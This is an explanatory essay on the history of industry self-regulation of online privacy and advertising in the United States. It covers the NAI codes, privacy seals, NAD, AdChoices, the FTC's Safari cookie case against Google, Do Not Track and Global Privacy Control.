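An advertising network places ads on many unrelated websites and can recognise the same browser on each by using a cookie, a small file the browser stores. If someone reads about back pain on one site and compares cars on another, the network can add both visits to a single profile. In the late 1990s these profiles usually carried a number instead of a name. That seemed likely to change when DoubleClick, a large advertising network, announced plans to combine its profiles with offline shopping data from Abacus, a marketing company. The plan led to investigations by the FTC and several states, a class action lawsuit and congressional hearings.

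Eight leading advertising networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) at a government workshop in November 1999, as complaints about profiling grew. By 2000 it had 12 members and a code, which the companies had negotiated with the FTC largely in private. According to Rubinstein, privacy and consumer groups got a single meeting, ten days before the FTC published its recommendations.

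The code's requirements depended on whether a network could connect browsing data to a named person:

- To build profiles without names, a network had to disclose the practice and let people opt out.
- To add a name to browsing data it had already collected, it needed the person's consent first.
- To add names to data it would collect in future, it had to give prominent notice and let people opt out.

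Members also could not target ads with certain sensitive information about identifiable people, such as medical data or Social Security numbers. A member could enforce the code by joining a seal programme that carried out random audits, or by commissioning independent audits and publishing them.

People who refused targeted ads on the NAI's website received another cookie recording that choice, and member networks were supposed to check for it before choosing an ad. But many people protected their privacy by deleting cookies, which also deleted the opt-out. The opt-out did nothing to stop newer tracking methods, such as hidden files stored by the Flash video player. The World Privacy Forum also found that it often failed to work at all.

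In July 2000 the FTC praised the code but still asked Congress for a law to back it up. It argued that a code could not deal with "recalcitrant and bad actors, new entrants to the market, and drop-outs". Its concern about drop-outs proved well founded, as the World Privacy Forum counted only two members by 2002. The count does not distinguish companies that quit from those that closed or merged after internet stocks collapsed, so loss of interest may not explain all of the decline. Either way, most networks were no longer promising to follow the code.

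The NAI then created associate members, which did not have to comply fully. By 2006 they outnumbered the full members. The NAI had hired TRUSTe, a privacy seal company, to handle enforcement, although TRUSTe was itself an NAI member for a year. TRUSTe published less and less about complaints against NAI members, and in 2006 it stopped reporting those complaints separately. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had conducted the required audits. No audit results became public, so consumers could not tell whether even the remaining members kept their promises.

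Online advertising attracted attention again in 2006. Newspapers reported that the Justice Department had demanded search records from Google, and AOL released about 20 million search queries that reporters used to identify one of its customers. The FTC held a workshop on the subject in 2007. In 2008 the NAI drafted a new code, this time asking for public comments. It published a 50-page response to the comments and changed the draft in many places. By the end of the year the NAI had 25 members.

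Gellman and Dixon attribute the NAI's decline and revival to the threat of regulation. The timing fits, but consumer groups were filing complaints and newspapers were covering profiling at about the same time, so companies also had to consider their reputations. The new code partly answered earlier criticism. The FTC commended the NAI for applying its access and security rules to more kinds of data, but objected that members could still bury the opt-out in a long privacy policy. The NAI also replaced outside compliance checks with reviews by its own staff.

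### The Online Privacy Alliance and privacy seals

Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, founded the Online Privacy Alliance in 1998, and by the following year it had more than 80 companies and trade associations as members. Members agreed to post privacy policies that covered notice, choice, access and security. The alliance did not monitor them or penalise those that broke this promise. It relied on other organisations for enforcement, mainly the seal programmes, several of which based their standards on its guidelines. The World Privacy Forum found little or no evidence that the alliance was active after 2001.

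A privacy seal was a badge that a website could display if it followed a programme's rules and accepted its checks. TRUSTe launched the first in June 1997 and had more than 500 licensees two years later. It reviewed licensees' privacy statements. It also planted made-up customer details in their databases, asked for the details to be removed, and checked whether the companies kept using them. If it suspected a violation, it could call in an outside auditor.

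The Better Business Bureaus' programme, BBBOnLine, began issuing seals in March 1999. Gellman and Dixon consider it much stronger than most programmes of its time. Companies had to accept its checks and take part in a dispute service with 17 pages of procedures. Yet only 244 companies had earned the seal by 2000, and the programme stopped taking applications in 2007. Gellman and Dixon suspect that its stricter requirements put companies off, though they found no official explanation. The fees can hardly have deterred large firms, since the annual charge was at most $3,000, even for a company with sales above $2 billion.

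A seal programme also depends on the companies it is supposed to discipline. In 2000, BBBOnLine withdrew a decision under pressure from the company involved and replaced it with a more favourable one. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, so revoking a seal would cost it money. Seals may also appeal most to websites that people have reason to distrust. In 2006, the researcher Ben Edelman found that SiteAdvisor, a website-rating service, rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. These ratings gave consumers little reason to treat the seal as a sign of safety, although they did not measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules.

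In 2014 the FTC used its deception authority against TRUSTe itself. It alleged that TRUSTe had claimed to recheck certified companies every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. During that time, consumers had no easy way to know that a seal might be out of date. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

Gellman and Dixon conclude that most of the early industry programmes failed and many disappeared. Programmes typically wrote their rules in secret, had few or no consumer representatives, covered a fraction of their industry and let members leave freely. Gellman and Dixon count a programme's disappearance as a failure, which is too strict if a law has made the programme unnecessary. They also left TRUSTe, a long-lived programme, out of their main review because it had changed so much. But their conclusion does not depend only on which programmes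 survived, since the NAI survived even though its enforcement had lapsed for years.

### A statute behind the codes

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act four months after the FTC asked for it in 1998. The act's safe harbor, described earlier, gave industry codes a legal role. Rubinstein compared this safe harbor with the NAI and the US–EU Safe Harbor Agreement and judged it the best of the three.

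One of his reasons is that industry could not choose the easiest principles and omit the rest. An applicant had to show the FTC how its guidelines matched each legal requirement, and the public could comment before the agency decided. The FTC approved four programmes, after asking three of them to revise or clarify their rules.

Because the statute also binds websites outside the programmes, a company gained less by staying out of them than an advertising network gained by leaving the NAI. The Children's Advertising Review Unit had only about ten members, but it also monitored other websites, so many of the cases it resolved probably involved non-members. Non-members had a reason to cooperate because the unit could refer them to an agency that could seek civil penalties.

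Rubinstein also found the safe harbor's checks more convincing than the NAI's, partly because the review unit published case reports. But the act's rules did not require programmes to publish their routine compliance reviews, so outsiders still had an incomplete record of members' behaviour.

The FTC had hoped that each industry would adapt its code to its own business and technology, but Rubinstein found that the four approved codes were very similar. Critics of the act also complained that children could avoid the consent requirement by claiming to be over 13, which a better industry code would not necessarily prevent.

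Gellman and Dixon think the safe harbor programmes show fewer signs of failure than the purely industry-run programmes, but mainly help the FTC enforce the statute. They suggest that companies showed little interest in copying the design because the main purpose of privacy self-regulation had been to avoid a law.

Rubinstein's comparison cannot show how much the industry programmes added to the statute, because there was no similar children's law without a safe harbor to compare it with. The FTC told Congress in 2007 that the programmes had successfully complemented its enforcement. At an FTC roundtable described by NYU Law, Rubinstein supported a comprehensive federal privacy law that would also cover adults. Industry would help write the rules, and the government would approve and enforce them.

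## Self-regulation of advertising and its link to the Federal Trade Commission

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the main American system for judging whether advertisements are true, works alongside the law, as the children's privacy programmes do. Section 5 of the FTC Act already prohibits deceptive advertising, and companies can sue competitors for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The advertising industry founded NAD in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation. According to BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs it, NAD has removed thousands of misleading claims from the market. NAD is probably the strongest American case for self-regulation because it has lasted more than fifty years, publishes summaries of its decisions, and reports to the FTC any company that defies it.

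### How the National Advertising Division decides a case

Suppose a toothpaste maker advertises that its product whitens teeth twice as fast as a rival's. The rival can challenge the claim at NAD, and so can a consumer or a trade association. NAD also starts about 20–25% of its cases itself after monitoring advertisements. A company pays between $8,000 and $48,000 to file a standard challenge, depending on its revenue and whether it is a partner of BBB National Programs. The toothpaste maker must then produce evidence for its claim. The rules, in BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry’s Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), set this timetable:

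| Step | Business days allowed |
|---|---|
| The toothpaste maker submits its evidence | 15 |
| The rival replies | 10 |
| The toothpaste maker gives its final response | 10 |
| NAD holds any meetings with the companies | 15 |
| NAD writes its decision | 20 |

If everyone uses all the time allowed and NAD doesn't ask for more evidence, a case takes 70 business days, or 14 weeks. NAD also has a faster track that settles a single simple issue in 20 business days. According to conference materials from the advertisers' trade association, ANA (2019), a rival might choose NAD because lawsuits are so expensive that companies save them for the most important disputes, and because the government seldom intervenes in purely competitive ones.

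If NAD finds the evidence too weak, it recommends that the toothpaste maker change or drop the claim. The company has five business days to agree or to appeal to the National Advertising Review Board. The board normally appoints five panelists, with three from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from the public. Nobody from a direct competitor may serve. Three votes decide a case, so the advertisers can outvote the other two members.

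NAD cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw an ad. If a company ignores a challenge, NAD issues a press release. After another five business days, NAD may send the file to a government agency, usually the FTC, and inform the media outlets that carried the ad. NAD can also ask a company that lost a case what it has changed, and it refers the company to the agency if the company has made no genuine attempt to comply.

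The FTC decides for itself whether to act on a referral. According to BBB National Programs, the agency gives these referrals priority, and a company can expect a call from an FTC lawyer. Companies that at first refused to take part often return to NAD, so a referral can work even if the FTC never brings a case. In a speech that BBB National Programs quotes, FTC official Andrew Smith said the agency's staff were committed to reviewing referrals and recommending enforcement "where appropriate".

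### How good the compliance record is

The law firm Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General* cites a reported 97% compliance rate with NAD decisions and credits the threat of referral. None of the early privacy codes could show a similar rate. But a rate based on decisions would leave out companies that refuse to take part, because NAD refers those cases without deciding them. If 100 companies were challenged, 10 refused to take part, and 87 of the other 90 complied, the compliance rate would be 97% for decided cases but 87% for all the companies challenged.

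The number of refusals seems to be small. BBB National Programs' *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019) put it at "a handful" of advertisers each year, including those that took part but rejected the result. Even so, the ANA reported that challengers had grown more frustrated by such refusals in 2018, and that companies had appealed more cases than ever before.

A company may also lose little by complying. Many advertising campaigns last only a few weeks, so a company may agree to drop a claim it no longer needs. The compliance rate does not distinguish this company from one that gives up its most profitable slogan.

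In 2025, a dispute between telephone companies tested NAD's authority over its largest users. In October, AT&T launched a commercial that counted NAD's past findings against T-Mobile and in which the actor Luke Wilson called T-Mobile "the master of breaking promises". BBB National Programs (2025) announced that AT&T had violated a rule against using NAD decisions for promotion, and demanded that it remove the ad and a related press release. The rule makes losing a case less embarrassing, which may persuade more companies to take part but also reduces the harm a misleading ad does to a company's reputation.

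On 30 October, AT&T (2025) asked a Texas federal court to declare that it had the right to issue the press release. It also asked the court to declare NAD's procedures unenforceable against it, according to Telecompetitor. In December NAD withdrew its demand and said the ad did not break its rules, according to MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*. AT&T dropped the lawsuit the next day, before the court decided whether the rules were binding. T-Mobile accused AT&T of pressuring NAD into the retraction, according to The Desk's *T-Mobile accuses AT&T of bullying NAD into retracting claim* (2025). NAD may have decided that AT&T was right, or that the lawsuit was too expensive to fight.

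T-Mobile refused to take part in an NAD inquiry into its claims about 5G capacity, citing AT&T's pending lawsuit, although that lawsuit was about publicity rather than how well NAD judges the truth of ads. NAD referred the matter to the FTC and state attorneys general, according to BBB National Programs. In January 2026 the review board found that T-Mobile had also failed to follow its recommendations in a separate case, which Verizon had brought over claims about savings (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026)).

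NAD's record therefore supports self-regulation as an addition to law more than as a replacement for it. Its threat to refer advertisers to the FTC depends on the law against deceptive ads. It also benefits from competitors who can see each other's ads and will pay to challenge them. Data collection is much harder to police this way. If an advertising network ignores a person's opt-out, neither that person nor a competing network is likely to notice.

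### AdChoices and the opt-out

Behavioral advertising uses records of people's activity across websites to choose which ads to show them. In February 2009, FTC staff published a report on principles for regulating it through industry codes. Several trade bodies, including the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), whose first code had mostly gone unenforced, then formed the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA). They published their own principles in July 2009 and launched their self-regulatory programme in October 2010. *AdChoices?* (Komanduri, Shay and colleagues, 2011) describes the principles as an effort to avoid an FTC push for new legislation. The website of one DAA member, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, listed "Fend off adverse legislation and regulation" as a core objective.

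The most visible part of the program was AdChoices, a small icon in the corner of an ad. Clicking it was supposed to lead to an explanation of behavioral advertising and a way to opt out. Websites had to display a clear link to this information on every page where companies collected or used data for behavioral ads.

Like the NAI's earlier system, the opt-out relied on cookies that people could delete by accident, though each company's cookie now had to last at least five years.

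Opting out did not have to stop data collection. Suppose someone opts out and then reads an article about depression. A network may not use that visit to choose ads for them, but it may still record the visit for other purposes, such as reporting to advertisers on the ads it delivered. Komanduri and colleagues read the privacy policies of all 74 NAI members in the summer of 2011 and found that many promised more than this minimum:

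| What members said would happen after an opt-out | Members |
|---|---|
| They would collect no data or stop tracking the person | 35 |
| They would collect less data | 7 |
| They would only stop showing targeted ads | 27 |
| They gave no definition of their own | 5 |

The opt-out also applied only to what a company did on other companies' websites. A person who had opted out of Yahoo's advertising network, for instance, could still receive targeted ads on Yahoo's own pages.

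### Whether AdChoices worked

Komanduri and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested the notices in spring and summer 2011. They opened four pages on each of the 100 most popular American websites and looked for pages where an NAI member was tracking visitors and at least one ad had no obvious connection to the page. They excluded drug ads on a medical website, for example, because the advertiser might have chosen the site for its subject.

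| | Spring 2011 | Summer 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that met these conditions | 164 | 155 |
| Share of those pages with a notice | 35% | 50% |
| NAI members whose privacy policies they read | 66 | 74 |
| Members that said they followed the DAA's principles | 2 | 18 |

The researchers could not tell whether a given ad was behavioral, so some pages may not have needed a notice. Industry estimates suggested that about 80% of ads were behavioral. If 80% of the pages needed a notice, and all the notices were on those pages, the summer figure would rise from 50% to about 63%.

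Stanford CIS (2011), a research centre on internet law, called the formal notice requirement for third parties such as ad networks "very lax" because a link to the DAA in a website's privacy policy could satisfy it. Some networks without a visible notice may therefore have complied, though few visitors to a site would have found the link.

Companies moved faster when they had a deadline. The Interactive Advertising Bureau's code, which added enforcement to the DAA's principles, required members to comply by 29 August 2011. That month, 22 NAI members changed their privacy policies, ten of them in the final week. Many websites added their notices as links at the bottom of the page, where readers might have to scroll far to find them.

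The opt-out itself had faults. In February 2011 the DAA's page failed to record an opt-out for one company in each of the three browsers the researchers used. In August the NAI's page failed for ten companies in Internet Explorer. Neither page worked in Apple's Safari browser on its default settings, which blocked the opt-out cookies. Four companies warned in their privacy policies that some earlier opt-outs might no longer work. People who had opted out of all member companies had to return to opt out of any that joined later.

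Even a working opt-out is of little use to people who don't understand it. In *Why Johnny can't opt out* (2012), Leon and colleagues tested nine tools for limiting behavioral advertising, including opt-out cookies and browser settings, with 45 people in a laboratory. They found serious usability flaws in all nine.

In a second study, *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Disclosures Communicate to Users?*, Leon's team showed ads to 1,505 people online and varied the icon and the words beside it. Half the participants remembered the ads, but only 12% correctly remembered the words. The team also asked people what would happen if they clicked the AdChoices icon. According to slides by one of the researchers, Cranor (2022), 56% thought more ads would pop up and 45% thought they could buy advertising on the site. Only 27% expected a page where they could opt out.

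Few people seem to have used the opt-out. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, a later study of transactions on an ad exchange, found that users who had opted out accounted for only 0.23% of American ad views. One explanation is that people care less about tracking than they say in surveys. A Google lawyer gave some support for this view in 2010, when he said that for each person who opted out through Google's own settings, about four changed the interests Google had listed for them and ten changed nothing. But all of these people had found the settings, and Cranor's figures suggest that most people would not have looked for them behind an icon.

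These problems continued on smartphones. The DAA issued guidance for mobile devices in 2013, but *I'm supposed to see that?*, a later study that gave 18 people test phones, again found major usability problems. More recently, a reporter for AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, clicked on the DAA's icon to stop seeing ads for a video game, but she could not opt out using the control it led to. The DAA replied that this control was not part of AdChoices, according to AdExchanger's *Heading Back Into The Trenches Of Notice And Choice*.

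The Better Business Bureaus ran an accountability programme to enforce the DAA's principles. In October 2013 the programme issued its first industry-wide warning, telling website operators to notify visitors when other companies were collecting data for behavioral ads. It began enforcing this duty in January 2014, four and a half years after the DAA published the principles (BBB National Programs, *Accountability Program Issues First Industry-Wide Compliance Warning*, 2013). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit described later decisions on the responsibilities of advertisers, agencies and platforms. These decisions mattered because several companies handle a single ad, and each could assume another would add the notice.

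AdChoices still appears to be operating in 2026. The compliance company TrustArc sells software for it and describes itself as one of only two technology providers for the programme (TrustArc's *Ads Compliance Manager*). But these sales don't show that more people now notice the icon or manage to opt out.

### Google and the Safari cookies

Safari users could not use the industry's opt-out pages, but Google told them that Safari's default setting, which blocked third-party cookies, "effectively accomplishes the same thing" as opting out of Google's advertising cookie. According to the FTC, Google then used hidden code to get around the block and, for several months in 2011 and 2012, placed tracking cookies on the computers of Safari users who visited sites in its DoubleClick advertising network.

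The FTC's complaint accused Google of misrepresenting three things:

- whether it would place tracking cookies on Safari users' browsers and collect their data
- whether it would use that data to show them targeted ads
- whether it followed the NAI's code, which required members to disclose how they collected and used data

The lawyers Halm and Scott called the case against Google the FTC's first effort to punish a company for allegedly violating an industry code. But the code was only one part of the complaint. The FTC could have brought a deception case based only on Google's statements to Safari users, which were more specific and easier to disprove. Without those statements, the FTC would have had to show that Google's disclosures fell short of the code.

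The penalty depended on an earlier case. When Google launched a social network called Buzz, the FTC accused it of breaking a promise to use Gmail users' information only to provide email (FTC, 2012). Google settled, and in October 2011 the FTC ordered it not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive practice under Section 5, but it can seek one when a company violates an existing order. Without the Buzz case, Google's statements to Safari users could have led to an order but probably not to a fine.

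In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million and to disable the DoubleClick advertising cookies it had placed through Safari, but denied liability. A federal court approved the settlement on 16 November, over the objections of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The FTC said the penalty was the largest it had obtained for violating one of its orders. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether Google's claim to follow the NAI code was deceptive.

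FTC commissioner J. Thomas Rosch objected that the $22.5 million penalty was tiny for a company of Google's size. He cited estimates that Google earned about $32 million a day, according to destinationCRM's *Google Pays $22.5 Million to Settle Consumer Privacy Case*. At that rate, Google would earn the money back in about 17 hours. The expected penalty would be even smaller for a company that might not be caught, about $5.6 million if the chance of detection were one in four.

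### Which promises the FTC could enforce

An industry code helps the FTC bring a deception case only if a company publicly claims to follow it. Komanduri and colleagues found that in early 2011, only 2 of 66 NAI members said in their privacy policies that they followed the DAA's principles, although the principles required them to say so. If any of the other 64 had ignored an opt-out, the FTC could still have based a case on the company's own privacy policy or its NAI membership, but it would have struggled to argue that the company had misled anyone about following the DAA's principles.

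The FTC also has to learn that a company has broken its promise. NAD's referrals include the disputed claim and usually name a competitor who cares about the result. In the Safari case, the FTC had specific statements to compare with the cookies Google placed. A promise about what a company does inside its own systems is harder to check by either method, because outsiders may never see the evidence.

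Even when the FTC can prove that a company broke a specific promise, it usually needs an earlier order, like the one against Google, to obtain a fine.

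## Do Not Track and the 2012 White House privacy plan

People who opted out through AdChoices lost their opt-out whenever they deleted their cookies. Do Not Track avoided this by letting people state their choice once, in the browser. Each time a browser requests a page, an image or an ad, it also sends the server a few lines of information called headers, such as the browser's name and the user's language. Turning on Do Not Track adds one more header, "DNT: 1". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains that people can clear their cookies without losing this header because it is not a cookie.

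The Do Not Track signal doesn't block anything. Suppose someone opens a news page with an ad from an advertising network, and the browser sends "DNT: 1" with its request for the ad. The network can then keep no record of the visit, keep a record but show an ad unrelated to the reader's history, or ignore the signal. The reader gets the same news page in each case and usually can't tell which the network did. The signal was therefore useless without a promise or a law about how companies would respond to it.

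### From a list to a signal

Do Not Track began as a stricter proposal in 2007, when consumer groups asked the FTC for a list modelled on the national Do Not Call list. Advertisers would report the web addresses they used for tracking, and browsers would block those addresses for anyone who asked. The request produced no result at first, according to *A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards* (Brookman, 2013), Senate testimony for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), one of those groups. In 2009 the researcher Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built a prototype that sent a header instead. Nobody had to maintain a list, and trackers didn't have to identify themselves, but companies could ignore the header and keep tracking, which blocking would have prevented.

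The FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, revived the idea in July 2010, and the agency formally recommended it in a draft report that December. Within a week, Microsoft announced blocking lists for Internet Explorer 9, and a month later Mozilla adopted the header. All the major browsers offered the header within several months, but websites did not change their behaviour when they received it.

In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, opened a working group to settle what the Do Not Track signal meant. Its members included advertisers, browser makers, privacy advocates and academics. They worked on one document about how browsers and servers would exchange the signal, and a second, which caused most of the disagreement, about what a company had to do when it received the signal.

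### The White House event of February 2012

On 23 February 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. Its seven rights were control over personal data, transparency, respect for context, security, access and accuracy, limits on collection, and accountability. Under respect for context, for instance, a running app that records a jogger's route to measure distance should not pass it to a health insurer. The Commerce Department would bring companies and advocates together to turn the rights into codes of conduct, and the administration would work with Congress on a law.

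According to the White House's *We Can't Wait*, companies that delivered nearly 90% of behavioral ads, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, had also agreed to comply when people used Do Not Track, and the FTC could enforce the commitment. This is the closest precedent for the July 2023 ceremony, because both times the White House announced a pledge by companies while asking Congress for legislation.

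The advertisers promised less in their own text. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which ran AdChoices, said it would begin work immediately on recognising browser signals and expected to finish within nine months. Mastria (2013), the DAA's managing director, set out the conditions in testimony to the same Senate hearing as Brookman. The promise applied only if the browser explained the effect of the choice, including that companies might still collect some data, and if the user made the choice personally rather than leaving it to the browser or other software.

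Mayer (2012), a Stanford graduate student in the working group, asked its mailing list that day whether he was right to read the pledge as the existing Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) programme plus two new demands on browsers. The White House also announced that advertisers would not release browsing data to employers or insurers for decisions about individuals. But the DAA's *White House, DOC AND FTC Commend DAA’S Self-Regulatory Program to Protect Consumers* (2012) traced that restriction to principles from 2011, which had "codified existing industry practices". Both promises therefore seemed easy to keep, so long as few people used the signal.

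Consumer groups still welcomed the plan. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA and CU Comment on Privacy Initiatives Announced By the Administration* (2012) called it an important path forward. The DAA's lawyer, Stu Ingis, saw the event as official recognition that self-regulation worked, and said many members of Congress thought business was best placed to give consumers choices.

### Microsoft switches the signal on

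At the end of May, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The DAA objected the next day. In June the working group agreed that browsers should not send the signal unless the user had chosen to. Microsoft then added the setting to the Windows 8 installation process, with "on" as the recommended option, but this did not satisfy the advertisers. In October the DAA said such a signal represented "browser-manufacturer choice" (The Next Web, *Ad industry body says IE10’s Do Not Track setting is not appropriate*, 2012). Trade associations excused their members from honouring it. Yahoo refused to honour the signal from Internet Explorer 10, although it had begun to honour it from other browsers.

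The advertisers' objection was fair, since the February pledge, which Microsoft had supported, required users to make the choice themselves. The advertisers also had a financial reason to object. By April 2013, fewer than 2 million people had used the DAA's own opt-out, in a country of more than 300 million. Three months later Mike Zaneis, general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, told the working group that his members were receiving Do Not Track signals from 20–25% of users and expected the share to reach 50% soon.

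If a network loses the same amount for each person it stops targeting, honouring a signal from 25% of people costs at least 25 times as much as honouring an opt-out from fewer than 1%. The *c* in the earlier inequality had risen sharply, while the threat of regulation had barely changed. Zaneis said his industry had at first been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, but that doing so was "no longer tenable".

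Nobody could say how many Do Not Track signals reflected a user's real choice. Shane Wiley of Yahoo pointed out that antivirus programs, browser add-ons and Wi-Fi routers could add the signal, and a server could not tell what had added it. Mozilla's Alex Fowler asked for published evidence that the signals were spreading as fast as advertisers claimed. The group's co-chairs concluded that the full extent of the problem was unclear.

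*The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014), a study based on interviews with participants, suggests that Microsoft's decision may have been the "death knell" of a process that was already stagnant. That stagnation matters because Microsoft's default cannot explain why companies also ignored Do Not Track requests from Firefox, whose users had to tick a box to send them. Mastria objected that the box did not warn people that some data collection would continue, but a sentence of explanation could have fixed that.

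The nine months ended in November 2012. In April 2013, Brookman told the Senate that only a handful of third-party companies responded to the signal. He argued that the trade groups could at least have required members to treat it as an opt-out under their existing code, as Yahoo and a few others did.

The White House had said the FTC could enforce the pledge, but the wording gave the agency little to enforce. The DAA had only "expected" to meet the deadline, much as AI companies in 2023 only "intended" their promises to last. A company that ignored the signal could also argue that the browser had not met the DAA's conditions.

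### Collection or targeting

Members of the working group could not agree whether Do Not Track should stop companies from collecting data or only from using it to target ads. By June 2013 they had two rival drafts, one from the co-chair Peter Swire and W3C staff, and one from the DAA and its allies. The drafts differed over what an advertising network could do after receiving the signal:

| Action by the network | Co-chair's draft | Advertisers' draft |
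|---|---|---|
| Keep a record, linked to the person, of the pages they visited | Only for permitted uses, such as security | Only for permitted uses |
| Keep a profile of the person's interests after deleting the page addresses | No | Yes |
| Choose ads from that profile | No | Yes |
| Show ads based on a visit to a single earlier site | No | Apparently yes |
| Give the browser a unique identifier | Only for permitted uses, and not if a reasonable alternative exists | Yes |

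In Wiley's example of how the advertisers' draft would work, a network could store a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers under a cookie numbered 1234. It would have to delete the addresses of the pages the scores were based on, but it could keep the scores and continue showing flower ads to someone who had turned on Do Not Track. To stop the ads, that person would also need to use the industry's cookie-based opt-out, the law firm Perkins Coie (2013) noted. The draft thus offered less protection from targeting than the DAA had promised at the White House.

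Advertisers said they needed detailed records for purposes other than targeting. They wanted to keep data for years to investigate fraud, for about a year to prove they had delivered an ad campaign, and for up to seven years to satisfy auditors. These periods were open to dispute. For example, the head of the body that set the one-year requirement told the group that the body had waived it when companies asked on privacy grounds.

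The DAA's best argument was that a standard protects nobody if companies refuse to adopt it, and its members were far more likely to adopt a mild one. Mastria also warned the Senate that limits on data could reduce the revenue that pays for free websites. He cited research by MIT economist Catherine Tucker, who found that a European privacy directive was associated with a 65% drop in ad effectiveness. The study measured whether people said they wanted to buy a product, so it did not directly measure lost revenue.

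Some advertisers also thought the rules would favour the biggest internet companies. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Brookman, West and colleagues, 2013), the group's April draft, let a website that someone deliberately visited keep collecting data as usual. A social network could therefore still choose ads by what people did on its own pages, while a small advertising network with no popular site would lose most of its data.

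Privacy groups replied that data can do harm even if nobody uses it for ads. EFF told the group that governments can demand stored records and that companies change their policies. It also argued that outsiders can more easily check whether a company collects data than how it uses the data. For instance, anyone with a browser can confirm that a network places no identifying cookie.

As a compromise, CDT would have allowed unique identifiers for narrow purposes such as fraud prevention, but not for market research. EFF, Mozilla and Stanford researchers proposed another compromise, in which networks would target groups of at least 1,024 people without being able to single out anyone in the group. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but insisted on using unique cookies to assign people to them, so the identifier would have remained.

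Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla preferred the co-chair's draft. Google and Opera submitted no comment. Brookman thought browser makers had started to compete on privacy after years of protecting the advertising business. They also needed an agreement less than the privacy groups did, because a browser can block cookies without anyone's cooperation. Safari already blocked most third-party cookies, and in February 2013 Mozilla announced that Firefox would do the same. More than 700 small publishers asked Mozilla to reconsider, according to Mastria.

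### How the group fell apart

In May 2013 a deal had still seemed possible. The group met in Sunnyvale, California, to discuss a framework that Ingis had presented, under which a DAA member that ignored the signal would break the DAA's rules. Nobody had approved every provision, but the framework assumed that the signal would stop targeted ads. The DAA's next draft dropped that assumption, and on 15 July the co-chairs rejected the draft as the basis for further work. Schunter and Swire (2013) explained in *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* that the draft was too close to existing practice because the signal would not change either targeting or collection.

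Mayer, who had argued for strict limits, quit that month, saying he saw no viable path to agreement. Swire left in August to join a government review of surveillance. The DAA withdrew in September. In a letter printed in AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group*, it accused Swire of abandoning the W3C's procedures and complained that the group still had no definition of tracking. The DAA promised to start its own process on browser signals.

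Procedure was a real problem, and Mayer, on the other side of the dispute, had made the same complaint. Tene and Hughes also doubt that a standards body run by engineers could settle a political dispute among lawyers and lobbyists. But better procedures might not have produced a definition of tracking, since every definition that satisfied privacy groups would have cost advertisers money.

The Network Advertising Initiative later left the group too. By then the group had shrunk from nearly 70 participants to barely a dozen, according to NAI's *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C “Do Not Track” Process*. In August 2015 the W3C published both documents as proposed standards. EFF supported the technical one but opposed the other, saying its loopholes would let companies claim to comply while continuing wholesale tracking.

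The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the signal. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because trackers could use the header to help recognise a browser. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025.

Congress had considered Senator Jay Rockefeller's Do-Not-Track Online Act, which would have required companies to honour a standard signal, but the bill never became law. Mastria told Rockefeller's committee that the DAA's tools already met the bill's goals and that legislation could stifle innovation. He was offering self-regulation as a substitute for the bill five months after the DAA had missed its own deadline, though his testimony doesn't show whether he persuaded any senator. Brookman, by contrast, saw the delay as a reason to ask for a general privacy law.

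### The Commerce Department's codes

The talks on codes of conduct began in July 2012 with mobile apps. A year later, participants finished the text of a code for short privacy notices. An app that followed it would tell users on one short screen whether it collected certain kinds of data, such as contacts, location or health information, and whether it shared them with outsiders such as advertising networks or data resellers. The code required disclosure but did not limit what an app could collect. Adoption was voluntary, but a developer that publicly adopted the code and then broke it could face a deception case.

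Talks on facial recognition, which opened in February 2014, proved harder. In June 2015 nine privacy and consumer groups walked out together, among them EFF, CDT and the American Civil Liberties Union. They had asked that companies get permission before using facial recognition to identify a stranger by name on a public street. The groups considered this a minimum, but industry representatives would not agree to it. A year later the remaining participants published recommendations that encouraged companies to consider various factors when writing their own policies but did not require consent in the case the groups had raised.

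Companies risked little by walking out or rejecting every proposal, because no statute would take effect if the talks failed. A credible bill might have changed this, but the administration took three years to publish a draft of its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act, in February 2015. The draft would have let companies use an FTC-approved code as a statutory safe harbor. Industry groups called it too burdensome, privacy groups called it too weak, and Congress did not pass it.

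### Global Privacy Control

In October 2020 a coalition of publishers, browser makers and privacy researchers launched Global Privacy Control, a signal similar to Do Not Track. It is also a single header, "Sec-GPC: 1", that blocks nothing itself, but its designers wrote it to fit an existing law. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to stop businesses above a certain size from selling their personal information, and regulations in force since August 2020 require those businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request. Later that year, voters extended the right to cover sharing data for behavioral advertising.

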